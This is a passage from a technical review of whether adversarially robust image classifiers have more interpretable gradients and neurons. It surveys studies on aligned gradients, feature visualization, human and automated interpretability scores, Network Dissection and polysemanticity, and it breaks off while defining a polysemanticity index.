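Srinivas and colleagues split the gradient g at an image into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it, g_off. They say that a model's gradients are aligned with the surface if this ratio is small:

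‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

They also define a model as robust off the manifold if noise perpendicular to the surface changes its output much less than noise in all directions. For small noise, the two definitions are equivalent. A small noise vector u changes the output by about g · u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖g‖² for the whole noise vector and σ²‖g_off‖² for the part perpendicular to the surface. Dividing the second by the first gives ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², the same ratio as in the first definition.

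So gradients look like plausible changes to an image when a model is insensitive to implausible ones. Robust training has this effect even though attacks and gradient penalties treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to the other part of the training objective, which is to classify the training images correctly. To do that, the model must respond to differences between the images, which lie along the surface. Training can remove sensitivity in the other directions without reducing accuracy on those images.

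Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and added noise along or perpendicular to the surface. As they made the training objective more robust, the models first became less sensitive to perpendicular noise, while their sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. In this range the gradients became aligned. When they increased robustness further, the models became less sensitive along the surface as well, and both accuracy and alignment fell.

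Here, robust training first removes sensitivity that was never useful, whereas in the linear example it removes signals that predict the label, so accuracy has to fall. Both may well happen in practice. The public ResNet-50 models already lose 2.6 percentage points of accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.5, which suggests that robust training removes some useful signals fairly early.

A gradient can lie along the surface of natural images without showing the object, since changing the background also gives a plausible image. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, the part of the image that bears on the class, from distractors that don't. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier involve only the signal. To test whether robust models come closer to this ideal, they added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits as a distractor. The standard model was already less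 sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger in the robust model. Signal and distractor may not separate so cleanly on ImageNet, where the background often helps to predict the class. They also acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved that robust training produces this kind of robustness.

### Training for aligned gradients

If robust training produces aligned gradients, does the reverse hold too? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. They added a penalty to the usual loss for each training image and each class:

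λ × (1 − cosine between the gradient of the class score and a target gradient)

Penalizing the length of the gradient was already known to make networks robust. Etmann and colleagues had warned that this effect could confound a test of alignment. The cosine avoids the problem because it constrains only the gradient's direction.

The targets had to come from somewhere other than a robust model. The simplest targets pointed from the training image to a representative of the class, which could be an arbitrary image from the class, the average of all its images, or the one most similar to the training image. For a more principled target, Ganz and colleagues used a diffusion model to find the direction that makes the image more probable as a member of the class, then subtracted the direction that makes it more probable as an image of anything.

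The models were tested with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | L2, ε = 0.5 | L∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Aligned, one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Aligned, class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Aligned, most similar image | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
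| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Every kind of alignment made the network far more robust than standard training did. With the diffusion targets, its robustness came close to that from adversarial training against L2 attacks, though it lost more accuracy. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, its accuracy under L2 attack was 66%, compared with 46% for L2 adversarial training. Results were weaker with more classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200, accuracy under L2 attack rose from 2% to 25%. A larger λ made the gradients look more like the target classes and the models more robust.

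The experiment shows that training for a certain kind of gradient is enough to produce a good deal of robustness. It's less clear that the robustness comes from the gradients' resemblance to objects. Pointing toward one arbitrary picture of a truck is not a very meaningful way to turn a frog into a truck, yet training with targets of this kind gave 47% accuracy under L2 attack. All the targets built from a fixed picture change slowly from one image to the next, so a network that matches them must have gradients that change slowly too. By the argument of Wang and colleagues, that alone could make it more robust. Ganz and colleagues also judged the alignment of the trained models by eye, reasoning that there are countless equally good ways to make an image look more like a class.

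They include a small example relevant to superposition. The data are points in a plane, clustered close to six positions along a straight line, with the two classes alternating. A network with 32 hidden neurons learned to classify them perfectly. Standard training produced a decision boundary that ran close to the line, so a small step sideways changed the predicted label, and accuracy under attack was 0%. Training with aligned gradients moved the boundary away and raised accuracy under attack to 75.5%. The attacks were too small to reach the position of another class. With 32 neurons for points on a single line, the network was hardly short of dimensions. It was vulnerable because the training data did not constrain its output beside the line, which is the problem Srinivas and colleagues describe.

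### What would tie gradients to superposition

Superposition could still contribute to the static. In the linear classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, the best attack for raising class t relative to class s is also the gradient of the difference between their scores, and the part of it that concerns some other class i is proportional to

wᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

where each w is the direction of a class in the hidden layer. Suppose that four classes share two dimensions, with directions pointing right, up, left and down. The gradient that favours "up" over "right" has the entries −1 for right, +1 for up, +1 for left and −1 for down. Half of its squared length concerns two classes that have nothing to do with the choice. With four dimensions and perpendicular directions, the entries would be −1, +1, 0 and 0.

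If superposition explains why robust models have cleaner gradients, the clutter in a standard model's gradients should consist of patterns that belong to other features, in proportions that can be calculated from their overlaps, and adversarial training should reduce that clutter in particular. If the other explanations are right, much of the clutter should be unrelated to any overlap, and averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image should reduce it. Researchers could test this first in the last layer, where they know the class directions, and then in earlier layers with an SAE's dictionary.

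Researchers could also vary superposition directly and measure its effect on gradients. The vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues have a narrow layer with between 20% and 100% as many dimensions as there are classes. Measuring their gradients against a diffusion model, using the method of Srinivas and colleagues, would show whether more dimensions make the gradients look more like objects when the training method stays the same. The models compared would need similar accuracy, since narrow layers can reduce it. Width alone is an unreliable measure of superposition, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can make a wide layer use only a few of its dimensions.

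The models of Ganz and colleagues have aligned gradients but were trained without adversarial examples. If they also had fewer features per dimension than standard models, that would suggest a real link between gradients and superposition. The very robust models of Srinivas and colleagues could be evidence against such a link. Their gradients stop improving and then get worse as robustness increases, so if superposition kept falling over the same range, the appearance of the gradients would not reliably indicate how much superposition a model has.

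## Are the neurons of robust models easier to understand or only easier to picture?

Researchers can compute an input gradient for any neuron in a network, as well as for a class score. Following a neuron's gradient for many steps produces an image that strongly activates the neuron, which is the basic idea of feature visualization. Robust models produce much cleaner images than standard ones. Their neurons may have clearer meanings, or the images may be cleaner only because the gradients are.

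### How feature visualization works

Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in the image, so researchers usually average a filter's activations over all positions and treat the average as one neuron. If a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, the method starts from random noise and repeats one update:

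x(t+1) = x(t) + α · ∇ₓ a(x(t))

Each step runs the image through the network, backpropagates the gradient of the neuron's activation to the pixels, and changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the activation. The PGD attack works much like this, but it raises the loss instead of a neuron's activation and limits how far the image can move.

This simple version fails on a standard network. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe the result as an image full of noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns to which the network responds strongly. Running the optimization for longer reveals some of what the neuron detects, but the noise still dominates. They thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples. They also suspected that the architecture was partly responsible, because layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring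 values leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Researchers therefore use techniques that favour natural-looking images. They can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, though this also weakens real edges. They can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that a pattern helps only if it still activates the neuron after these changes. The strongest technique uses an image generator trained on photographs. The optimizer changes the generator's input instead of the pixels, so the results look realistic, but it is hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the generator.

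### Pictures from robust models without aids

If a model produces recognizable pictures without any of these aids, everything in the pictures comes from the model. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that robust models produce recognizable pictures without them. They trained ResNet-50 models with an L2 limit of 3 on ImageNet and on a simplified version with nine broad classes, and studied the last layer before the class scores.

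Researchers started from photographs or noise and took 200 plain gradient steps to activate one neuron. With a standard model, the result often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns. With a robust model, the result contained recognizable features such as stripes or red limbs. A given neuron produced the same feature from different starting points, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most strongly. By starting from a photograph and stopping early, the researchers could add stripes to it and leave the rest mostly intact.

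Engstrom and colleagues also used random shifts and rotations with a standard VGG16, an older network that had given them the best pictures among standard models. The pictures improved but were still much harder to recognize than those the robust model produced without shifts and rotations. They judged this by eye.

Two further experiments used the whole layer. In the first, called inversion, they took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂ and looked for the change δ that minimizes

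‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

where R(x) is the list of the layer's activations on x. In a standard model, the changed source could have almost the same activations as the target while still looking like the source. In a robust model, it came to look like the target, even if the target belonged to a class that was not in the training data. The robust model's activations also couldn't get close to the target's unless the image moved much farther than the L2 distance of 3 used in training.

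In the second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues interpolated between two images by mixing their activations, λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂), and searching for an image that produces the mixture. As λ changed, the robust model gave a plausible transition from one object to the other, without the double-exposure effect that comes from mixing pixels.

Inversion and interpolation provide little evidence about individual neurons because both depend only on distances between activations. A rotation like the one in the fur and wheels example makes the neurons polysemantic but leaves those distances unchanged. Of the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, only those that activate a single neuron depend on how features line up with neurons.

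### Can people predict what a neuron responds to?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understood neurons by asking them which of two photographs activated a neuron more strongly. One photograph activated it very strongly and the other very weakly. As a guide, participants also saw a set of nine example images with high activation and a set of nine with low activation. These examples were other ImageNet photographs in the natural condition and feature visualizations in the synthetic condition. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

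The researchers compared nine networks:

- GoogLeNet, which is another name for InceptionV1
- a standard ResNet-50, a wider version of it and a robust version
- three other architectures trained in the standard way: DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B and a vision transformer
- a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that had first learned from 400 million images using CLIP, a method that matches images with captions.

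The study tested 84 neurons per network, each picked by choosing a layer at random and then a neuron within it. For each network and condition, it recruited 63 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person completed 40 real trials, which gave 30 answers per neuron. In total, about 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

The researchers made the visualizations with the established method and its usual aids, adding a reward for differences among the images in each set. For each neuron, they searched for the largest reward at which the images still activated the neuron at least as strongly as any photograph did. They left the transformers out of the synthetic condition because they had no generally accepted way to visualize transformer neurons.

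In the synthetic condition, people predicted the robust ResNet-50's neurons significantly better than the standard one's, and better than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. But for every network, including the robust one, people did far better with photographs than with visualizations. In the natural condition, they scored about 80% on all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The researchers would have considered a difference of 10 percentage points practically relevant. They concluded that none of the design choices they tested, including scale and training scheme, made individual neurons easier to understand.

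The natural condition, which uses photographs, is the better test of whether the neurons are clearer. The photographs are equally sharp for every network, and choosing them requires the neuron's activations but not its gradient. If adversarial training gave neurons clearer meanings, people should predict their responses better with both kinds of examples, whereas if it only improved the synthetic pictures, the benefit should be limited to the synthetic condition. The results look more like the second case.

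This does not rule out a small benefit. In the researchers' pilot study, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15. With 84 neurons per network, the difference between two networks then has a standard error of

0.15 × √(2/84) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The study could easily have missed a real advantage of three or four points, especially after the correction for comparing many pairs of networks.

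The robust model's advantage in the synthetic condition shows that its visualizations were more informative as well as cleaner. Participants always chose between two real photographs, so they were using the visualizations to predict how the neuron responds to real images.

Neither condition directly tests whether a neuron has a single meaning. Suppose a neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, and its nine high-activation examples show five cats and four cars. A participant who then sees a car next to an unrelated image will probably choose the car, so a polysemantic neuron can get a perfect score.

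The task also tests only a neuron's extreme activations. When the researchers drew the two photographs from slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. They ran these harder versions only on the standard ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. A robust neuron with fewer meanings might be easier to interpret at moderate activations, where a polysemantic neuron's weaker meanings could matter more.

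### Scoring neurons automatically

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to human judgements. For each of the two photographs q, the program computes

m(q) = average similarity to the high-activation examples − average similarity to the low-activation examples

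If q₊ is the photograph with the stronger activation and q₋ the other, the predicted chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(c · [m(q₊) − m(q₋)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and c is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. For individual neurons, the score has a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, which is about as high as the noise in the human answers allows. It also correctly predicted which untested neurons people would find easy or hard.

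The researchers scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, using photographs as examples. The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. The networks included robust ResNet-50 models, but the analysis focuses on accuracy, layer type, depth and width rather than adversarial training. Still, given this range, the average scores of the robust and standard ResNet-50 can differ by at most 0.11.

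More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a single ResNet-50, the score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy rose. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for example for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Robust models are less accurate than standard ones, so if a robust model did score higher, its neurons might just be simpler, as they are in other less accurate models. A fair comparison would need a standard model of similar accuracy.

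Neurons in wider layers also scored higher, at least in convolutional and linear layers. The researchers consider this a hint that width helps, as one would expect if extra dimensions reduce superposition. But deeper layers generally scored higher too, so depth could confound the result.

A more recent study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), used tests that might detect polysemanticity better. People predicted where in a new image a feature would be active and described what the feature represents. Describing a feature with several unrelated meanings should be harder than matching it to one of several examples. But the study tested SAE features instead of neurons, in six vision transformers, and compared models trained on labels with general-purpose models such as CLIP. It did not compare robust models with standard ones.

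### Why a clean picture can hide several meanings

Each run of the optimizer produces one image, which may show only one of the things a neuron responds to. A neuron might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but the two can't fill the same pixels. Once the image contains a faint cat, the easiest way to raise the activation further is often to make the cat clearer, so the car may never appear.

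Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert gave examples of pictures that show only part of what a neuron detects. One picture had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they produced several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. Photographs that activated the neuron confirmed that it mostly detects the texture of fur, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another neuron, the same method produced images of cats, foxes and cars. The method can also mislead, since rewarding differences may add unrelated details such as eyes.

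Engstrom and colleagues started the optimization from different points, which partly guards against missing some of a neuron's meanings, because different starts could lead to different ones. But if one meaning is much easier for the optimizer to reach, every start may lead to it.

A cleaner gradient can also improve the picture without changing what the neuron detects in photographs. Suppose that a neuron's activation is the sum of two parts:

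a(x) = g(x) + n(x)

Here g responds to cat faces and car fronts, and n responds to faint pixel patterns rarely found in photographs. On photographs, n is close to zero, so the neuron's polysemanticity comes from g. Suppose that at the starting image the gradient of n is perpendicular to that of g and three times as long. Then the faint patterns account for 90% of the squared length of the first step, and the picture soon fills with noise.

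If adversarial training removes n and leaves g alone, the picture may become a clean cat face, but the neuron still responds to the same photographs, including those of cars. The amount of superposition needn't have changed. In a real network, adversarial training would probably change both n and g, so we can't tell from the picture alone how much of the improvement comes from g.

There is some evidence that visualizations are more useful to people when the gradient changes direction less during optimization. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied 84 InceptionV1 neurons that had been scored on how well people could predict them from visualizations. They started optimization from the photographs that activated each neuron most and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. Neurons whose gradient turned less over the first few steps had higher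 scores (correlation −0.36). The correlation weakened over longer runs, and another measure of how straight the optimizer's path was did not correlate significantly with the scores. The researchers call the result preliminary. It fits Wang and colleagues' finding that gradients change less over short distances in robust models, which could help explain why people did better with a robust model's visualizations.

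### Can visualizations of robust models mislead?

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose feature visualizations are deliberately false. In one design, a small detector distinguishes photographs from visualizations. A neuron then outputs the signal of a feather detector for photographs and that of a donut detector for visualizations, so its visualization shows a donut although it responds to feathers in photographs. Doing this to every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

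A second design relies on visualizations usually activating neurons much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added a component with a large negative bias, which keeps it inactive on photographs and lets it switch on only when the activation is unusually high. In a standard ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

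They then tried both designs on a robust ResNet-50 trained with an L∞ limit of 4/255. Without retraining, the detector still distinguished photographs from visualizations 99.2% of the time, so the first design would work on this model too. The second needed an adjustment because photographs and visualizations produced more similar activations than in the standard model, and some photographs activated a neuron slightly more than its visualization did. The researchers therefore based the threshold on the 99th percentile of activations on photographs instead of the maximum. They again made the pictures nearly identical, and accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%.

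A robust model's visualizations seem to resemble photographs more closely in how strongly they activate neurons, while remaining easy to tell apart from them. We wouldn't expect an ordinary network to contain a donut circuit like the one in this experiment, so the experiment shows only that a robust model's visualizations can still be misleading.

For an unmodified network, Geirhos and colleagues devised a check that compares activity in the earlier layers. If a visualization of the "cat" score explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in those layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, visualizations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class, and the similarity rose only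 in the last third. Different colours and textures might explain the low similarity in the earliest layers, but the similarity stayed low in layers that detect parts of objects.

They ran this check only on InceptionV1. It would be useful to run it on robust models too, because it could show whether their cleaner pictures also activate the network in a more natural way. But a visualization of a polysemantic neuron could pass the check while showing only one of the neuron's meanings.

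Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points is generally not enough to predict its other values, even for many quite simple functions. One exception that could apply to robust models is a function that changes very slowly. Suppose a neuron's activation runs from 0 to 1 and can change by at most L per unit of L2 distance. Every image within a distance of 1/(2L) of the image that activates the neuron most must then produce an activation of at least 0.5.

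For real photographs, this guarantee would require an extremely small L. If the pixel values of two 224-by-224 colour images typically differ by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the images are about 97 apart, because 0.25 × √150,528 ≈ 97. To guarantee an activation of 0.5 at that distance, L would have to be about 0.005 or less. Adversarial training with an L2 limit of 3 only controls the loss within a distance of 3 from each training image, and does not directly constrain a hidden neuron's response to a photograph 97 away from its visualization.

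### Different images with the same activation

Another way to understand a neuron is to look for very different images that activate it about equally. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, did this without gradients. They started from an image that strongly activates the neuron for a class such as "cup". They then used an evolutionary search to adjust the input of an image generator, keeping that activation high while making the new image as different as possible from the original. They measured the difference in pixels or in the activations of a middle or deep layer.

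Tausani and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained with an L2 limit of 3, and asked 25 people to choose the correct label for each image from 12 options. The robust model's images were easier to recognize. Cleaner gradients can't fully explain this advantage, because the search that produced the images used no gradients and used the same generator for both models. But the advantage shrank when the search measured differences in deep layers, because the robust model's images became harder to recognize and the standard model's became easier. They conclude that adversarial training did not make the model's high-level invariances (changes that don't affect its class scores) more interpretable.

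This test is broader than looking at one ideal image, but its main comparison used class neurons, which are each trained to match one label. It therefore can't show whether hidden neurons have fewer meanings.

Even for class neurons, recognizable pictures don't ensure that a robust model classifies images as people do. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to create 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between two categories for these images. On average, 17 other robust models agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images were chosen to be difficult for robust models, so the gap may well be smaller on ordinary photographs.

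## Does each neuron in a robust model respond to fewer unrelated concepts?

A polysemantic neuron can have a clean visualization, and people can often predict its strongest responses. Researchers therefore have to look at the range of images that activate each neuron to find out whether adversarial training makes neurons respond to fewer unrelated concepts.

A study may find three results that are easy to confuse. More neurons may match a known concept, such as "stripes" or "dog", and be named after it. Neurons may detect simpler things, such as a colour instead of an animal. Or each neuron may respond to fewer unrelated concepts. Only the third result means less polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to dogs and car wheels is still named "dog" if it matches dogs well enough, and a neuron that responds to both red and stripes is simple but polysemantic.

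### How Network Dissection names a neuron

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the automatic method behind much of the evidence. It uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of these labels apply to individual pixels. A neuron's activations at all positions in an image form its activation map. The method works as follows:

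1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation maps.
2. Find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region above that level.
4. For each concept, compare the neuron's regions with the labelled regions across the images.

The comparison uses a measure called intersection over union:

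IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one region)

The IoU is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. Even a very selective neuron can have a low IoU, because its regions cover only about 0.5% of the total area. If sky covers 10% of the area, a neuron that fires only on sky has an IoU of about 0.5/10 = 0.05.

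People checked whether each name described the image patches that most activated its neuron. For an AlexNet (an early convolutional network) trained to recognize scenes, they accepted 71% of the names in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden's colours and textures fit few neurons well. When other people had written the names, they accepted 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first. A neuron that detects something missing from Broden doesn't get a good name.

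A neuron can pass the threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the best match. Standard Network Dissection therefore discards the information that would show whether a neuron is polysemantic.

### Robust networks have more texture and colour detectors

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) applied Network Dissection to standard versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and to robust versions trained with an L2 limit of 3. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. In AlexNet, colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. Across the three architectures, about 10% to 15% of the neurons examined switched to colours or textures.

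The remaining object detectors also became simpler. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer neurons for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings.

Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) had made a similar comparison earlier in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. Their adversarial training differed in that it used a one-step attack, mixed perturbed images with ordinary ones, and added a loss that kept the network's internal activations similar on both. The table gives the percentage of neurons that matched a concept on ordinary images. The last column adds up all six kinds of concept.

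| Network | Training | Texture | Object | Part | Any concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Standard | 13.3 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 38.7 |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 20.7 | 16.4 | 4.3 | 42.2 |
| VGG-16 | Standard | 11.9 | 34.6 | 10.2 | 62.4 |
| VGG-16 | Adversarial | 18.0 | 30.9 | 8.6 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 12.7 | 33.8 | 4.3 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 21.3 | 33.8 | 6.8 | 69.8 |

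After adversarial training, more neurons matched a named concept, mainly because more of them matched a texture. In AlexNet and VGG-16, the total number of other detectors fell. Judged only by the number of matched neurons, all three networks became more interpretable, but that number doesn't show whether any neuron stopped responding to a second, unrelated concept.

The names given to neurons can mislead, since the robust networks had more texture detectors than the standard ones but relied less on texture. Chen and colleagues also tested the networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When a network recognized either the shape or the texture, the robust networks chose the shape 67% of the time on average and the standard ones 25%.

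Chen and colleagues switched off AlexNet's neurons one at a time. In the standard network, texture detectors mattered almost twice as much for decisions based on texture as for those based on shape. In the robust network, they mattered about equally for both. One neuron in the standard AlexNet had the label "spiralled" but responded to circular patterns, including clocks and car wheels, and it helped the network recognize clocks by their shape. Chen and colleagues warn that a single label doesn't fully describe what a neuron does.

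Chen and colleagues found a similar shift toward simpler detectors without adversarial training, in a ResNet-50 trained on images whose textures had been replaced with random artistic styles. Fine-tuning that network on ordinary ImageNet photographs brought back object and part detectors. Simpler neurons can therefore result from a change in which image properties are useful, and don't by themselves suggest less superposition.

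### Counting the concepts that each neuron matches

Chen and colleagues also counted how many concepts each neuron matched with an IoU of at least 0.01. The average fell from 26.07 in the standard AlexNet to 22.43 in the robust one, a drop of 14%, and ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. This count comes closer to measuring polysemanticity than counting names does, but it has several problems.

The IoU threshold of 0.01 is very lenient. If a concept and the neuron's regions each cover 0.5% of the total area, only about 2% of the neuron's regions need to show that concept to meet the threshold. Many of the 20 or so concepts per neuron may just happen to appear in the same places.

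The concepts can also be related. In Broden, a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". A neuron that responds only to the legs of black cats could match all three, even though it has one meaning. A dog detector might match several parts of a dog and a few common coat colours. If adversarial training turned it into a stripe detector, the number of concepts it matches could fall without any change in polysemanticity.

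The photographs that most strongly activate neurons labelled "striped" are more suggestive. Chen and colleagues show one such neuron from each of the five convolutional layers in a standard and a robust AlexNet. In the standard network, the later neurons also responded to curly patterns and dog faces, whereas those in the robust network responded only to things like bars, grids and zebras. This is consistent with a fall in polysemanticity, but the comparison covers only five neurons per network, chosen because they matched "striped" best.

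Dong and colleagues designed a score that does take account of whether concepts are related. For each neuron, let pᵢ be the share of its activating images that belong to class i. The neuron's consistency is

Σ pᵢ pⱼ aᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of classes i and j

where aᵢⱼ measures how closely related two classes are. It is 1 for a class paired with itself and falls towards 0 as the classes get farther apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. Suppose half of a neuron's images show Persian cats and half show tabby cats, with a relatedness of 0.8. Its consistency is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the tabby cats were trucks, with a relatedness of 0, its consistency would be 0.5.

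On ordinary images, adversarial training hardly changed the average consistency of neurons in the last convolutional layer. It went from 0.0162 to 0.0161 in AlexNet, from 0.0296 to 0.0287 in VGG-16 and from 0.0261 to 0.0251 in ResNet-18. On adversarial images it rose in all three networks, most in ResNet-18, from 0.0133 to 0.0206. So the training made it harder for an attacker to activate a neuron with the wrong kind of image, but didn't narrow the range of ordinary images that activate the neuron.

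These scores are very low. A neuron whose images were spread evenly over 38 completely unrelated classes would score about 0.026. But a neuron can score low without having many meanings. A stripe detector might respond to zebras, tigers and shirts, and its score would be low because these are far apart in WordNet, even though it has one meaning. An earlier paper with the same title, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), presented a related score as a measure of both how consistent and how high-level a neuron's feature is.

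Adversarial training produced more texture detectors in the same networks, which should lower consistency and could have hidden a real fall in polysemanticity. Still, consistency is the nearest thing to a polysemanticity score for comparable standard and robust networks, and it did not improve on ordinary images.

### What people see in robust neurons

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses the neurons in the second-to-last layer of a robust ResNet-50 to explain why image classifiers fail. This only works if people can understand the neurons, so the researchers asked 312 crowd workers to describe them and collected 5,971 answers on 1,200 visualizations. Each visualization had photographs that strongly activated the neuron, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the photographs altered to activate it more.

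The workers' average ratings of ease and confidence were both above 3 for more than 800 visualizations. Workers also found the views useful. Fewer than 1% of the visualizations had a majority of workers choose "none" when asked which view helped most.

Workers who find a neuron easy to describe may still disagree about what it detects. To measure agreement, Singla and colleagues turned each description into a vector based on the meanings of its words, then averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of workers. They published scores for five examples that workers found easy and five they found difficult. For the longer descriptions, of up to 15 words, agreement averages 0.42 in both groups. One of the "easy" neurons drew the short descriptions "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face", which had an agreement score of 0. We can't conclude much about the other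 1,190 examples from these ten, but they are a reason not to treat the ease ratings as evidence that a neuron has a single meaning.

Singla and colleagues also interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners, who each looked at neurons relevant to two groups of images. Ten could describe the neurons for both groups. The other four had trouble describing the neurons for one group, in some cases because a neuron seemed to represent two or more concepts, such as sky and wires. Some neurons in robust models evidently still look polysemantic to people.

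The study had no standard model as a control. The researchers did compare visualizations from a robust and a standard model for five classes, and found the robust model's much easier to interpret, but they judged this themselves, by eye, and left a human study of the difference to future work. They also selected neurons that helped to predict classification errors, which may not be typical of the layer.

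*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) reports three relevant experiments. Its main idea is to replace a network's last layer, which normally uses all 2,048 neurons for every class, with a sparse one that uses only a few dozen.

In the first experiment, people saw the visualizations and weights of five neurons that a robust ResNet-50 used for an unnamed class. They chose which of three photographs the model would rate most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one; guessing would give 33%. Both versions had the same robust neurons, so the improvement came from using fewer of them per class, and robust neurons alone were not enough to make the ordinary version understandable.

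The second experiment used images that the same robust model, with its sparse layer, had misclassified because of a single neuron. People judged that the neuron's visualization matched the image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen neuron. This is good evidence that the visualizations reflect what activates the neurons. But the random neurons came from the same robust model, so the experiment doesn't compare it with a standard one.

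In the third experiment, Wong and colleagues picked neurons that the model used for two different classes, such as marimba and ice lolly. People saw the three images from each class that most activated the neuron and said whether all six shared a visible pattern. This is close to a direct test of polysemanticity. If a neuron responds to marimbas and ice lollies for unrelated reasons, people should find no common pattern, although they might also miss an unfamiliar one. The researchers ran this experiment only on a standard ResNet-50. Repeating it on a robust one would be an easy way to address the question.

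None of these studies had people compare robust neurons with standard ones. The main study that did is still the one by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no clear advantage for the robust model when people used photographs as examples.

### Scoring polysemanticity directly

More recent methods look for separate groups among the images that activate a neuron. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, combine three tests into one number, the Polysemanticity Index (PSI). They first find the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron and use CLIP to turn each into a vector, so that patches with similar content have similar vectors. They then calculate:

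- **Separation (S).** An algorithm divides the vectors into two to five clusters. For each patch, a is its average distance to the others in its cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. S is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b), for whichever number of clusters makes it largest.
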